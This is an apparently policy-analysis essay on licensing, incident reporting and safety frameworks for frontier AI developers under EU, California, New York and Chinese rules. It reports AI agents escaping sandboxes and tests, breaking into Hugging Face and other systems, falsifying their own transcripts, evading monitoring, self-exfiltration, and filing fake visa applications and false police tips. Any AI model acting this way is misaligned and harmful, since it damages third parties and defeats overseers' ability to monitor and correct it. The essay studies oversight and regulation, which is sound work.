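FirstEnergy kept its licence but couldn't restart the Davis-Besse reactor without the NRC's approval, which took two years. Repairs, running costs and replacement power cost about $640 million over that time. As a condition of restarting, the company had to commission an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture every year for five years. A company can therefore hold a licence without being free to use it. NRC managers also departed from the usual grading rules by applying the procedure for overseeing closed plants with performance problems. That procedure normally called for a significant finding, which Davis-Besse didn't have.

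### Whether an AI developer should lose its licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues from universities, AI companies and non-profits, suggested licensing as one way to regulate frontier developers. It discussed how a regulator might punish particularly egregious breaches, such as when a developer fails to comply with required standards and ignores repeated instructions from the regulator.

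One critic replied that this was far too lenient for a technology that might kill everyone. A regulator couldn't wait for a firm to ignore several warnings, the critic argued, because a single breach might be enough to cause disaster. The critic wanted government auditors to check firms during training and to be able to revoke a licence partway through a training run. A contributor to the paper answered that no regulator can guarantee perfect compliance, and that the models of the time and their near successors didn't require it. The aim was to have an ordinary regulatory process running before more dangerous models arrived.

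The contributor was right that nobody can guarantee perfect compliance, as the nuclear record shows. But the two sides were partly arguing about different decisions, stopping an activity and revoking a licence, which need different triggers. The 36-hour rule requires a reactor to shut down at the first leak, whoever is to blame, and lets it restart after repairs. A frontier licence could likewise require a developer to suspend a model within a day of finding that its safeguards against weapons requests had stopped working. The regulator could reserve revocation for firms that hid the failure or refused to fix it. That would answer much of the critic's worry without a promise of perfect compliance, though only for breaches that somebody detects in time. The contributor judged one breach tolerable for the models of 2023 and shortly after, so that judgement can't settle what a regulator should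 tolerate now.

No American or EU law yet makes release depend on an official's approval, so registration is the closest thing to a licence that a developer can lose. New York's amended RAISE Act requires large developers to keep a current disclosure statement on file that names their owners. Suppose a firm pays what it owes but leaves one owner off the statement. The state could treat this as a trivial breach, an error in a valid filing that the firm must correct, or as a total one, deciding that the firm has no valid statement and has been unregistered since the day it filed.

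### Certificates that firms can do without

Ball's proposal is milder than a licence because certification would be voluntary. The government would authorise private bodies, possibly several in competition, to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse its models. An uncertified developer could still train and sell models, but would face the ordinary risk of being sued. Losing certification would therefore be expensive but wouldn't close the business.

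Partial compliance also complicates certification that protects firms from lawsuits. Usage monitoring is one of the safeguards that Ball wants frontier governance to encourage. A certified firm might neglect it for three months, during which a customer uses its model for fraud. If the certificate alone guarantees protection, the victims can't sue, even though the firm broke the condition most likely to have helped them. If protection requires perfect compliance, it is worth very little, because a good lawyer will nearly always find a lapse. A legislature could instead remove the protection only for harm to which the breach contributed. A court would then have to trace the cause of the harm, which courts do all the time, but it wouldn't have to grade the firm's overall compliance.

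When certifiers compete, developers might choose the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but even if they work, two certifiers with different methods could give the same certificate to firms of very different quality. Someone comparing the firms would need to know what each certifier required.

### Permission before release and withdrawal after it

China has gone further towards requiring permission. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider whose public service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024 shows how a graded test can inform a binary decision. Testers put sampled questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate list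 of questions that it ought to refuse.

A service fails the first test with a score of 89% and passes with 91%, though users would hardly notice the difference. The tests mostly concern illegal or politically unacceptable content, and the measures don't cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the Chinese public. The number of registered services is therefore a count of permissions, and is poor evidence of how the services behave after registration or of what models companies use only in-house.

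In the EU, by contrast, a provider can put a general-purpose model on the market without a permit, and the Commission can act against it afterwards. Stan notes that the Commission's powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first, and can make binding any commitments the provider offers.

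Withdrawal is the nearest thing in current AI law to revoking a licence. But a model stays on sale while the Commission decides whether to order its withdrawal, whereas under licensing a new model stays off the market until the authority approves it. Withdrawal also applies only to the European market, so the company could go on developing the model and selling it elsewhere.

The Commission can test an AI model while customers are using it, an advantage the NRC lacked in 2001, when nobody could properly inspect Davis-Besse's nozzles while the reactor was running. Because the Commission can also demand information, it is less likely to need a shutdown to find out whether one is necessary. It might still need one if the danger lies in something it can't test from outside, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

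### Which licence questions have degrees

Grades are useful for some questions about a licence and meaningless for others:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the firm have a licence? | Yes or no |
| Does the licence cover this activity? | Yes or no for each activity, even if the boundary is vague |
| How much of the application is complete? | Any share, though the regulator must still grant or refuse each permit |
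| How well does the firm keep the conditions? | Any degree, duty by duty |
| How serious is a particular breach? | Any degree |
| Must the activity stop now? | Yes or no, for each activity |
| Should the firm lose its licence? | Yes or no |

A regulator can let breaches of permit conditions add up until the holder loses the permit. British drivers get penalty points for each offence, more for serious ones, and a driver who collects 12 within three years is normally banned from driving for a time. The system uses a graded record of offences to make an all-or-nothing decision about whether someone may drive. An AI regulator could copy this for late reports and documents with too little detail, where a pattern matters more than any one lapse. It would work badly for the gravest duties, because even the first breach could be catastrophic.

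## Incident reporting when the number of incidents is unknown

Penalty points work for drivers because police and cameras record offences whether or not drivers admit them. AI regulators have few such independent records, and learn of an incident mainly when the developer reports it or an outsider makes it public. The hypothetical developer that reported two of its four incidents scored 0.5 for that duty, but those four were only the incidents the assessor knew about. If there were 20, the developer reported a tenth of them.

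### From noticing an incident to reporting it

To report an incident properly, a developer must notice it, recognise that the rule covers it, file in time and include everything required. An assessor can grade each step, but needs different evidence for each.

Detection is the hardest part to grade, because a firm can't list the incidents it missed. An assessor can get round this by planting incidents. Suppose testers, with management's agreement, have an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) try 20 times to send files out of the firm's network. If the monitoring staff don't know about the test and catch 15 of the attempts, the firm scores 0.75 for detection, at least for that kind of incident.

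A grade should also reflect how quickly a developer detects an incident. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI would deserve a good grade for detecting this incident but a bad one for controlling it.

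To grade classification, the assessor needs the firm's internal log. Suppose it lists 400 events, of which the firm reported eight. The assessor picks 100 of the other 392 at random and decides that the firm should have reported two of them. At that rate, the firm wrongly withheld about eight incidents in total, so it reported roughly half of what it should have. The estimate is rough because it depends on two events that another reviewer might have classified differently.

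Where the reporting deadline runs from discovery, as in California, an assessor grading timeliness should use alerts and staff messages to find out when people at the firm first knew of the incident, rather than rely on the date the firm puts on the form.

To grade completeness, the assessor can compare each report with the list of required contents. A first report may lack detail because the firm doesn't yet know much. The final report that the EU's Code of Practice requires is a better test, because the assessor can check it against what outside investigators later find.

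The assessor shouldn't average the four grades, because an incident has to pass through the steps in order. A firm that detects 20% of its incidents and files a prompt, full report on each averages 0.8, even though the regulator hears about only one incident in five. To estimate the share that reaches the regulator, the assessor should multiply the share of incidents the firm detects by the share of detected incidents it recognises and reports. With the figures above, that is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38. Timeliness and completeness describe only the reports that arrive, so a firm could do well on both by reporting only its easiest cases.

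### When an incident is serious enough to report

None of these grades means much until somebody settles what counts as an incident. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. But lawmakers wrote the definition with AI systems in mind, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an article from a legal research institute, explains. In the Act's terms a model is a component, at its core a set of weights, and a system is a model that someone has set up for a particular use. Lawmakers added the rules on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and left the definition as it was. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

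- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A model hacking into a software company doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. Harm to property comes closest, but "property" in the rules on AI systems seems to mean physical objects.

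The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. One of their examples is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that because the model is the attacker in this example, the guidelines also cover a model that attacks somebody else. The Code of Practice has a similar category. Neither document binds companies or courts, so a firm that relied on the law's literal text might turn out to be right.

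The Commission has also drafted guidance on the same definition for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a breach of fundamental rights is reportable under the draft only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes one system causes one event. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which raised prices by reacting to one another without being instructed to coordinate.

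Their objection also affects how incidents are counted. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face or the events leading up to it, and about 700 of them took part in the attack itself. An assessor could count the attack as one incident or as about 700, and the two counts would give very different reporting rates.

California's definition is narrower in most respects. SB 53 has four categories of "critical safety incident", each with a condition attached:

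| What happens | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Someone steals a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury results |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage exceeds $1 billion |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

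In its recommendations for amending the statute, LawAI says that every category except deception requires physical harm to have already occurred. (Sufficient property damage would be enough for the catastrophic category, even if nobody were hurt.) A foreign state could therefore copy the weights of the most capable model in California, and the developer would not have to report it until the theft led to an injury.

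The deception category has a different weakness. A developer must judge whether the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI thinks no developer can do so with confidence. A firm may not report the behaviour because it honestly concluded that the risk hadn't materially increased, or because it preferred not to investigate, and an assessor reading the log afterwards would struggle to tell which.

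Under California's SB 53, an incident report may earn full marks for completeness and still give the state very little information. The developer has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. Updates are optional, and the law doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand an investigation or a follow-up.

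### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

Three of OpenAI's incidents between May and July 2026 show how much a judgment of compliance depends on how an incident is defined. In the best-known one, agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the public and reported the attack to the European AI Office.

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident under the EU AI Act. The attack did no physical damage, so it probably wasn't a serious incident on a literal reading of the Act, though it probably was on the Commission's reading. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI said it didn't intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident had begun. LawAI argues that Sol's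 involvement was enough to bring the incident within the Act, since a model can lead to an incident indirectly, and that the report then had to cover the internal model as well. If only the internal model had taken part, the Act might not have covered the break-in.

California's position on Hugging Face is unclear too. Nobody was hurt, which leaves only the deception category. Some agents falsified their own transcripts, but it's hard to say whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. It's also not publicly known whether the internal model was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model under the statute.

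The RubyGems incident happened two months earlier, in May. RubyGems is a public registry of code packages for the Ruby programming language. According to LawAI, OpenAI agents flooded it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said its agents had used the platform only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

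Independent security researchers made the OpenAI incident public on 11 September. A week later, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

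It is unclear whether this was non-compliance. On the literal definition, OpenAI's silence was lawful because nothing physical broke. On the Commission's reading, an attempt to steal credentials through a public registry looks like a cybersecurity breach, and the dispute would be over whether it was serious and whether the models involved fell under the Act. If the incident was reportable, OpenAI missed the Code's five-day deadline even if it learned of the incident only from the researchers. If it knew in May, it was about four months late. It also matters whether OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, which would be a detection problem, or knew and decided not to file, which would be a judgement about classification.

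In June, OpenAI agents breached a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which delivers the country's health and social payments. They accessed public and non-public files. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the European AI Office.

In the Australian case, OpenAI waited 84 days before telling a government that it had been inside the government's computers, which is a long time by any ordinary standard. The delay doesn't show that OpenAI broke the AI Act, because the Act's reporting duty is to the AI Office and telling the victim is a separate matter. OpenAI may have told the AI Office on time or not at all, so this case is also unclear and will remain so until OpenAI or the Commission says whether there was a report.

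Set against each rule, the three incidents come out like this:

| Incident | What OpenAI did | Literal EU definition | Commission's reading | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Reported to the AI Office | Report probably not required | Report probably required, so OpenAI complied | Unclear |
| RubyGems | Filed no formal report | Lawful silence | Non-compliance if the breach was serious and the Act covered the models | Probably lawful silence |
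| Australian portal | Told the agency after 84 days; unknown whether it told the AI Office | Probably lawful silence, if it was silent | Unclear | Probably lawful silence |

An assessor who used the literal definition would find no reportable incident and would have to leave OpenAI's reporting rate blank. An assessor who counted all three incidents as reportable would give it at least one out of three, or two out of three if OpenAI did tell the AI Office about Australia. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly, since it reported the most serious incident and not RubyGems. The record fits that explanation, but it would also fit if OpenAI had better information about Hugging Face.

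The number of reports is also uncertain. In a fourth incident, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board for several months. Asked about this on 7 September, a Commission spokesman said he could confirm "in this case" that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Після інцидентів із ШІ-агентами OpenAI в Єврокомісії уважно стежать за ситуацією*. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, took him to mean a report on the wiki. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report. The Commission didn't say when the report arrived or under which article OpenAI filed it, so outsiders couldn't use either detail to work out which incident it covered.

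### The missing denominator

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills (2026) reported this in *Scoop* from unnamed sources, so the figure needs some caution. The incidents included escapes from sandboxes (closed test environments), attempts to avoid monitoring and the hijacking of websites. Some happened in the real world and others in tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most weren't known to have done harm.

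OpenAI had by then disclosed six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior" in a voluntary announcement on 16 September, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Dividing six by tens of thousands would not show what share of its incidents the company disclosed, because the larger number covers at least two companies and includes failed attempts and deliberate provocations. No current law requires anyone to report those one by one.

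The larger figure also depends on how much testing the companies do. Mills notes that they carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one kind of test, in which the model couldn't finish its task without escaping. At that rate, the same model would make 150 attempts in 10,000 runs and 1,500 in 100,000, so a company that ran more tests would look worse in a table of incident counts. The 1.5% rate is more useful than either total because it accounts for the number of runs, although a company can still change it by choosing easier or harder tests.

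Reports to a regulator are ambiguous for a related reason. The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that developers report. If a developer files 10 reports one year and 20 the next, it may have had 40 incidents in both years and doubled its reporting rate from 25% to 50%. Or it may have kept reporting 25% while its incidents doubled from 40 to 80. The regulator's files would look the same in either case, although the first would be good news and the second very bad.

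Other evidence can help distinguish better reporting from an increase in incidents. If outside researchers search just as hard in both years and find about the same number of incidents, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If the number they find also doubles, incidents have probably increased. Planted incidents can also help, since a jump in the share the firm catches would explain at least some of the new reports.

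### Estimating the total from two lists

A regulator with two independent lists of incidents can also estimate how many incidents are on neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist who wants to know how many fish are in a lake catches some, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of the next catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of the fish in the lake.

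Suppose developers reported 12 incidents last year, outside researchers found 10 without using the developers' reports, and four incidents are on both lists. Altogether that makes 18 different incidents. The developers had reported four of the 10 that the researchers found, so the best guess is that they report 40% of all incidents. If 12 is 40% of the total, the total is 30:

*N* = (12 × 10) ÷ 4 = 30

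So about 12 incidents are on neither list. The simple formula tends to give too high a figure when the numbers are small, and it can't give one at all if the lists have nothing in common. Statisticians often use a correction that goes by the name of Chapman's estimator:

*N* = (13 × 11) ÷ 5 − 1 = 27.6

This puts the reporting rate at about 43%. With so few incidents, neither estimate is precise. One more match between the lists would have lowered the simple estimate to 24, and one fewer would have raised it to 40. A rough 95% range around Chapman's figure runs up to about 41 incidents, and the total can't be below the 18 already known, so the reporting rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 67%. Even this wide range makes it unlikely that developers are reporting nearly everything.

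The bigger worry is that the lists aren't independent. An incident that makes the news is more likely to be on both lists, since researchers look into it and the developer can hardly avoid reporting it. That inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate of total incidents too low and the estimate of the reporting rate too high.

Suppose three of the four shared incidents were front-page news and no other incidents were. Without those three, the developers reported nine incidents and the researchers found seven, with one on both lists. The simple formula then gives a total of 63, or 66 with the three famous incidents added back, and a reporting rate of 18%. Chapman's version gives 39, or 42 with the three added back, and a rate of 29%. With only one match left, neither rate is very reliable, but both are well below the original estimate of 40%.

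A partial remedy is to check whether the developer reported each incident before outsiders published it. The assessor should take later reports off the developer's list for this calculation, because they are weak evidence of how many incidents the developer would have reported unprompted. If OpenAI filed a report on RubyGems now, it would be worth having, but the assessor should take it off the list too.

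The estimated reporting rate can also be too low if developers and outside researchers look in different places, because few incidents will then be on both lists. Developers mostly see what happens inside their own networks, and outside researchers see only the agents that reach public websites. The estimate covers only incidents that each list had some chance of including, so it leaves out any that left no trace.

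The lists also have to use the same definition and the same unit. If researchers count every strange thing an agent does and developers count only what the law requires them to report, most of what the researchers find will be lawfully missing from the developers' list. An assessor would have to remove those cases before doing any arithmetic, and RubyGems suggests that the choice of which ones to remove could be disputed.

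### How much doctors leave out

Researchers have measured under-reporting much more thoroughly in medicine. In many countries, doctors are supposed to report suspected harmful drug reactions to a national authority. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions found through an intensive search with those the authorities had received through ordinary reports. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

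The 94% figure shouldn't be carried over to AI. Doctors are busy, see many patients with many symptoms, often can't tell whether a drug caused them, and in some countries have no legal duty to report. A frontier developer keeps detailed logs, employs people to read them, and could be penalized for not reporting. But it also has more to lose by reporting, because it is more at fault for an incident than a doctor is for a drug's side effect.

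Still, the drug studies give a reason to doubt that serious incidents will reliably be reported, and they show a way to check. An auditor could read all of a developer's logs for one randomly chosen week and compare the incidents found with those the developer had reported to the regulator. The developer must not know beforehand which week the auditor will choose. This would give a denominator for calculating the reporting rate, if only for one week at one firm, and no AI regulator is known to have had even that so far.

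### Events that nobody has to interpret

According to LawAI, Executive Order N-9-26 requires California's Government Operations Agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services and propose changes to the law. The proposals must include a new definition of critical safety incidents that is broad enough to cover a loss of control like the Hugging Face attack.

LawAI proposes basing the definition on observable events. A developer would have to report whenever someone gained unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, a model bypassed its developer's controls, a model carried out a cyberattack on its own, or an incident damaged or disrupted critical infrastructure. It wouldn't matter whether anyone was hurt. The duty would also cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including unreleased ones and those below the computing threshold, which would settle the doubt about the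 internal model at Hugging Face. The Hugging Face attack would clearly be reportable, and RubyGems probably would be too, if the agents were bypassing controls on their internet access.

An observable trigger makes classification much easier to grade, because an assessor can check whether the event happened without guessing how the developer saw the risk. It doesn't improve detection and could make it worse, because a firm that must report every incident it finds has a reason to look less carefully. LawAI would therefore add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It would also require firms to keep evidence for five years and let the state compel records and testimony, so that an investigator could still find out what a firm missed.

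The proposal may also produce a very large number of reports. If "got round its developer's controls" includes every sandbox escape in testing, the tens of thousands of incidents that Mills describes could contain thousands of reportable ones. If developers sent in 30,000 reports a year and an official spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 7,500 hours, or about four people working full-time. Fifteen minutes is hardly enough for a serious case, and officials would have to find the serious cases among the rest.

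It would be better for developers to report each incident that reaches somebody else's computers separately, and to send a regular summary of incidents inside a test environment. The summary would give the number of escapes and the number of test runs, which the regulator now lacks and needs in order to calculate how often escapes happen.

The same summary could include near misses, in which a model tried something dangerous and failed or somebody stopped it in time. According to Hennis, who writes for a firm that sells AI compliance training, the Act doesn't mention near misses, but the Code of Practice mentions them three times. A signatory must take them into account when it identifies risks, and may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model because of them. The Code doesn't clearly require signatories to report each near miss to the AI Office. LawAI wants California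 to require reports of near misses and of any other incident that the developer considers material to public safety, public health or national security. Compliance with the second requirement would be hard to grade, because even after showing that an incident happened, an assessor can rarely show whether the developer considered it material.

### Protecting firms that report

Firms also need a reason to report. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $2 million in legal fees, extra scrutiny and lost business, and there was a 10% chance of somebody finding out if it stayed silent. California's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty for staying silent is at most $100,000. A firm that cared only about money would not report. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a firm with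 a turnover of $10 billion. A 10% chance of that fine is an expected penalty of $30 million. The same firm would report in the EU if it thought getting caught would probably lead to a fine near the maximum, and if the duty to report clearly applied.

Raising penalties and improving the odds of discovery would both give providers more reason to report incidents. A safe harbour would too, by reducing what they stand to lose by reporting. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps a little. LawAI suggests that the EU could go as far as aviation does, where someone who reports an incident is protected from sanctions. In a milder version, the AI Office would announce that it treats providers who report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would monitor them before considering punishment.

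A careless firm could escape any penalty by reporting the results of its carelessness. A sensible safe harbour would therefore cover only the incident as the firm reported it. The firm would lose the protection if it withheld part of what happened, reported only after outsiders had found out, or failed to fix the cause. It would still have to compensate its victims. The American nuclear regulator's decision to stop counting certain faults that operators find themselves follows the same reasoning, and has the same side effect on the figures. Reports ought to go up in the year after a safe harbour starts, and the increase would not mean that safety had declined.

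### "Not optional"

The federal government long had no rule on incidents. In September 2026, its framework for advanced models still had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models caused before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 9 October, the White House Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up five days earlier, said that notifying the government of incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional".

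Incidents involving Anthropic's models prompted the statement. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that, during testing, one of the company's models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. In late September, Anthropic discovered the incidents involving government systems, and on 8 October it told the State Department about the applications.

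The Force said that companies must disclose incidents "immediately" and that it wouldn't tolerate delay. Anthropic had taken roughly one to two weeks from discovery to disclose. That would miss a 72-hour deadline and probably meet a 15-day one, if either applied to fake visa applications. "Immediately" gives an assessor neither a starting point nor a deadline. The statement also didn't define an incident or, as Curi and colleagues note, explain what would happen to a company that failed to report one.

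It isn't clear that the statement created a legal duty. On 17 October the head of the Force, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as something it was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The Force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to send the president its recommendations. For now, a company that ignores the statement would anger the White House, but an assessor couldn't say which rule it had broken or how many days late it was.

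## Safety frameworks that firms write and codes they sign in part

A company that ignored the White House's statement on incidents would be hard to fault because officials never wrote the rule out in full. Safety frameworks are published in full on companies' websites, but they pose a different problem because the companies write them themselves.

### A rule of the firm's own choosing

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The law sets few minimum requirements for the framework's content.

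Suppose one developer promises to test each new model "as appropriate to the risk", and another promises to give two outside groups 20 working days each with it. The first promise is almost impossible to break, while anyone who has the dates can check the second. An assessor can only mark a firm down for promises specific enough to be broken, so a firm can protect its score by making fewer specific promises.

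Politics partly explains this design. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If the state is right, OpenAI didn't have to report its best-known incident to California, and the incident added no reporting violation to its record.

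The design still has some merits. Developers know their systems better than legislators do, and testing methods change faster than statutes. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance, so a firm can't promise a lot in public and quietly do less. Outsiders can also check whether a firm is following its framework if the promises in it are definite. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and both times it relied on fairly specific commitments.

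### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" commitment

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards.

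OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the commitment. In the safety report released with the model, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had meant the passage in the safety report to clarify it.

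Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have admitted it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks unaided.

The Midas Project reads the safeguards as compulsory for any model with a high cyber rating, while OpenAI reads them as compulsory only if the model also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to assess that autonomy. Under its reading, whether a model with a high cyber rating must have the safeguards therefore depends on proxy tests that OpenAI chose and experts it employs.

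Courts tend to read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they also tend to read an ambiguous penalty in the defendant's favour, here the firm's, because people should have fair notice of what can get them punished. A firm that wrote the rule itself has little basis for claiming it lacked notice. For self-written frameworks, the first approach seems better, if only because the second would reward firms for drafting badly.

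California's Attorney General took no public position. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It has sections on four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the commitment that led to the second accusation. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and assigning it a "risk tier" from one to three in each. The tier determines which precautions the company must take.

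OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the safety reports for these models mention no tiers and have no sections for the four categories. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

OpenAI said again that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the newer one explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI's website similarly says the newer framework applies parts of the company's existing approach to particular legal duties.

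This answer fails if the Frontier Governance Framework is the one SB 53 requires, as Forlini reports, because OpenAI then has to follow all of it, including the parts that its older system doesn't match. The answer would work if the framework were only a guide to things OpenAI does elsewhere. The Midas Project says the older system includes no assessment of loss of control. Loss of control had occurred at Hugging Face two months earlier, so the gap is hard to dismiss as a difference in terminology.

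An assessor using a checklist would find that 12 tiers were due, four for each of three releases, and that none were published. An assessor grading substance would give some credit for the cyber evaluations that OpenAI published under its other system, but none for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. It could then have kept its promise to assess its models, and the dispute would be about whether it met SB 53's separate requirement that release reports summarise a developer's catastrophic-risk assessments.

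The accusers are longtime opponents of OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed both the Midas Project and Calvin in 2025. They called it intimidation, and OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk. This history is a reason to read the accusers' account of OpenAI's motives with care. It matters much less for their claim about the missing tiers, since anyone can check the safety reports.

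No official is known to have ruled on either accusation by December 2026. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not the penalty section of SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported in November that no court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law. Whether a large developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework is therefore still untested.

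### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

OpenAI's critics accused it of not following its own rules, but a firm can avoid that charge by changing the rules first. Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

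Suppose a new model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the safeguards need another three months, and a rival is four weeks behind. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to stop, and continuing would have been a serious breach, but the new policy allows it to continue. The policy change therefore raises Anthropic's adherence on this point from zero to perfect, even though its conduct is the same.

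Nothing suggests that Anthropic was in this position when it made the change. If it never was, it complied fully with its pause commitment both in January, when it had no occasion to pause, and in March, when most of the duty was gone. Its yearly compliance scores would stay at 100% despite the change.

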